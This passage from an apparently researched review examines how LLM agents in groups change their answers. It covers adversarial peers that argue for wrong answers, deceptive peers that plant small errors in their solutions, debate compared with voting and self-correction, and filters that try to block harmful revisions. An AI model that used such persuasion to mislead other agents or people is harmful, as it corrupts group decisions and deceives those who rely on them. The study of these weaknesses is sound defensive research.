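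These figures probably overstate how readily an agent abandons its own view. The deciding agent had not answered the question beforehand, and it was instructed to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents" and not to explain. When it followed the majority, it was partly following those instructions.

The adversaries' ability also mattered, even though the prompt didn't identify it. When Qwen2.5 7B made the decision against three adversaries, its accuracy on all the MMLU-Pro questions was 29.9% if they were also Qwen2.5 7B, 25.2% if they were GPT-4o, and 22.6% if they were the larger Qwen2.5 14B. Ko and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was a slightly weaker adversary than the 14B Qwen because a model finds arguments from its own family more persuasive.

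A single adversary could lower accuracy further by writing more. Ko and colleagues lengthened its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs. On questions about social stereotypes, Qwen2.5 7B then lost 3 to 4 points of accuracy. Qwen2.5 14B lost about 10 points on questions whose text clearly gave the answer, and almost nothing on questions whose text left it open. Three paragraphs can contain more arguments than one sentence, so length alone may not be the cause.

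Hao and colleagues examined the content of an explanation more closely. They told each model that it had earlier given the right answer, then showed it a wrong answer from one peer. The table shows how often the model adopted the wrong answer in 500 cases.

| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
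| General text that does not solve the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong solution | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

All three models were most vulnerable to a plausible wrong solution, while empty text persuaded GPT-4o but dissuaded DeepSeek. The researchers drew the cases from questions on which GPT-4o had already seemed easy to mislead, so the table is weak evidence of which model is easiest to mislead in general.

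### Debate among copies of one model

In a multi-agent debate, agents answer a question, read each other's answers and reasons, and revise, often for several rounds before a final vote. Early studies, including one by Du and colleagues in 2023, reported that debate improved accuracy. But a debate also involves several answers, a vote and a chance to reconsider, and any of these might help even if the agents never saw each other's answers and reasons.

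In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested this with teams of ten copies of a small model over three rounds. In the debate condition, each copy saw the other nine copies' answers and shortened reasons. In the self-correction condition, each copy revised its answer alone. Both conditions ended with a vote. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which consists of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which covers subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

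| Questions and model | One agent, one attempt | Debate | Self-correction | Tokens per question: debate, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 18,240, 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 23,816, 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 17,809, 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 17,401, 6,170 |
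| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 28,631, 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 18,723, 7,009 |

Debate usually beat a single attempt but never beat self-correction, which used less than half as many tokens. The differences for Llama were too small to rule out chance. On GSM-Hard, Qwen did better still, at 63.2%, when its copies read reasoning about unrelated problems instead of each other's work. A single agent given ten times the usual space to check its own answer was also about as accurate as a debate, or more accurate.

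Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard may be partly due to the 350-token limit on each reply. In a trial with the same limit on MMLU-Hard, reading other agents' reasons led Ministral to write so much that 82.2% of its answers were unusable. Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the limit for MMLU-Hard but not for GSM-Hard.

Debate also made agreement a less reliable sign of accuracy. On MMLU-Hard, an average of 90.1% of the copies in a Qwen team supported the team's most common answer after a debate, compared with 81.7% after self-correction. But the debating teams were right less often.

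### How much voting explains

Hao and colleagues measured what each part of a debate contributed on their 4,900 questions:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 75.13% | 700 |
| Vote among five copies | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Reconsidering alone, then voting | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Seeing others' answers, then voting | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Reading answers and reasons, then voting | 77.35% | 7,019 |

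Voting accounts for about half of the debate's gain over one copy, and reconsidering alone accounts for the rest. Hao and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Choi, Zhu and Li, *Debate or Vote*, which found that an initial vote explains much of the improvement credited to multi-round debates.

Reading others' reasons did help individual copies. On the questions where the copies disagreed, they averaged 45.9% accuracy after reading reasons and 42.2% after reconsidering alone. However, the exchange turned 107 wrong majorities into right ones and 107 right majorities into wrong ones. A copy that adopts the majority's answer becomes more accurate if the majority is right, but its switch doesn't change the result of the vote.

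These results cover identical copies answering multiple-choice questions, where no agent has documents or tools that the others lack. Agents with different information have more to tell each other.

### Learning whom to trust

An agent that can't judge an answer may still be able to judge who gave it. If it knows which of a peer's past answers were right, five right answers in a row favour a peer that is right 90% of the time over one that guesses between two options, by odds of about 19 to 1. The same record barely separates peers whose accuracy is 80% and 70%, with odds of about 2 to 1. (Inferring a co-player's strategy from its past moves works in much the same way.)

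Language models do not automatically use such records. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models alongside one peer that was always right and one that was always wrong, then swapped the peers' reliability in the test. One version of Qwen 2.5, which could read the peers' reasoning, scored 86.5% on coding questions before the swap and 89.2% after it. It had evidently learned to judge the new answers and ignore the peers' records. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy fell to 32.4%.

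One remedy splits the task into two stages. In the first, the agent sees only the record of five earlier questions and names the peer it judges most reliable. It has to use the record because it can't yet see the new question. In the second, it sees the new question, the peers' answers and its own summary of the record, then gives its answer. During training, the agent is rewarded for naming the right peer in the first stage and for answering correctly in the second.

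The main tests used four peers. In the ordinary setting, they were Google's Gemini 3 Flash and three much weaker models. In the deceptive setting, one peer defended the right answer while the other three presented solutions with small planted errors. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro when the agent could read the peers' reasons.

| Model | Alone | Ordinary peers, no record | Ordinary peers, two stages | Deceptive peers, no record | Deceptive peers, two stages |
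|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B (trained) | 70.0% | 78.9% | 84.4% | 78.9% | 90.0% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 75.6% | 82.2% | 86.7% | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.4% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 82.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 87.8% | 98.9% |

The larger models followed the two stages without extra training. The test had only 90 questions, so one question is worth about one point. The large gains among deceptive peers also depend on the generous assumption that the honest peer knows every answer. An agent that identified this peer could copy it and score almost 100%.

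A peer's good record can also mislead an agent. When Zhou and colleagues made the previously reliable peer wrong and the unreliable one right, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40 points. An agent that relies on peers' records needs some protection against a peer that has changed, or that has earned trust in order to abuse it.

### Do varied models help?

Different models should share fewer errors, which would raise the effective number of opinions. The evidence so far is mixed. Gemini 3 Pro gained nothing from the ordinary peers above, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that the strongest of them, Gemini 3 Flash, had much the same knowledge as Pro.

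In *One Axis, No Brake* (July 2026), Hu found that groups of different models scored 60–66% on a test of common misconceptions, while their best members scored 71–77%. This comparison is demanding because it assumes someone knows in advance which model is best. Without that knowledge, the relevant comparison is with the group's average member. Hu also cites Zhu and colleagues (2026), who found that debate helped when agents started from varied answers and adjusted their views according to well-calibrated confidence.

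### Can an agent filter out harmful changes?

An obvious safeguard would be to keep the changes that correct errors and block those that introduce them. Hu, who was also a co-author of the experiment with six invented peers, argues that this is harder than it sounds:

1. A change is harmful if it replaces a right answer.
2. To block only harmful changes, a filter must therefore determine whether the first answer was right.
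3. A model's own signals, such as its stated confidence, reveal this only imperfectly.
4. A filter that relies on those signals will therefore let some harmful changes through, block some useful ones, or both.

The first two steps are true by definition, so the argument depends on the third. Hu measured it by the chance that the best available signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Across six families of models, the scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.89. The problem remained in larger models. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen scored 0.81 on science questions and 0.67 on questions about common misconceptions.

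Filters did no better in practice. One based on confidence blocked about 95% of harmful changes, but also most of the useful ones. Hu also altered the models' internal activity along the direction that distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Within the range a developer might use, this changed how often the models revised their answers, but harmful and useful changes rose and fell together.

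An imperfect filter can still help. Suppose it blocks 70% of harmful changes and 30% of useful ones, roughly the rates Hu measured. If 60 of 100 changes are harmful and 40 are useful, the filter turns a net loss of 20 right answers into a net gain of 10. If only 30 are harmful and 70 are useful, the group gains 40 right answers with or without the filter. If even fewer are harmful, the filter reduces the gain. A developer therefore needs to know what share of changes are harmful before deciding whether to use a filter.

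Hu's definition also counts every change from a wrong answer as useful, even if the new answer is also wrong. In the experiment with five copies of GPT-4o, about a third of the changes caused by seeing others' answers were from one wrong answer to another. Blocking these changes does no harm, so a filter's real losses may be smaller than Hu's figures suggest.

A larger gap in the argument is that other agents can also provide evidence about the first answer. If their errors are partly independent of the model's, they will disagree with it more often when it is wrong, so their disagreement is informative. Hu's invented peers always disagreed with the model, so their disagreement was no evidence that it was wrong.

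Hao and colleagues tested a filter with real peers, and it also failed. They used the copies' first answers and confidence to predict which copies would adopt another's answer. This worked fairly well (0.80 on the same scale), but they were less able to predict which copies would make a harmful change (0.66). They then urged the 20% of copies most likely to change their answers to think independently. Among these copies, harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points and useful ones by 2.1, with no detectable effect on accuracy.

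A second test used the answer key to select copies that were right at first and had not changed their answers when working alone. Among the fifth of these most at risk of adopting a wrong answer, the same advice raised accuracy by 14.6 points, though selecting them required already knowing that their first answers were right.

The problem is worst on hard questions, where most of a group may start out wrong. On questions about common misconceptions, Hu's simulated groups ended with the right answer at least 71% of the time when most agents started out right, but at most 32% of the time when most started out wrong. Increasing the group from 6 agents to 24 made no difference. Hu recommends giving agents new evidence before they revise their answers, such as a retrieved document, a calculation or an independent check, but did not test groups with such tools.
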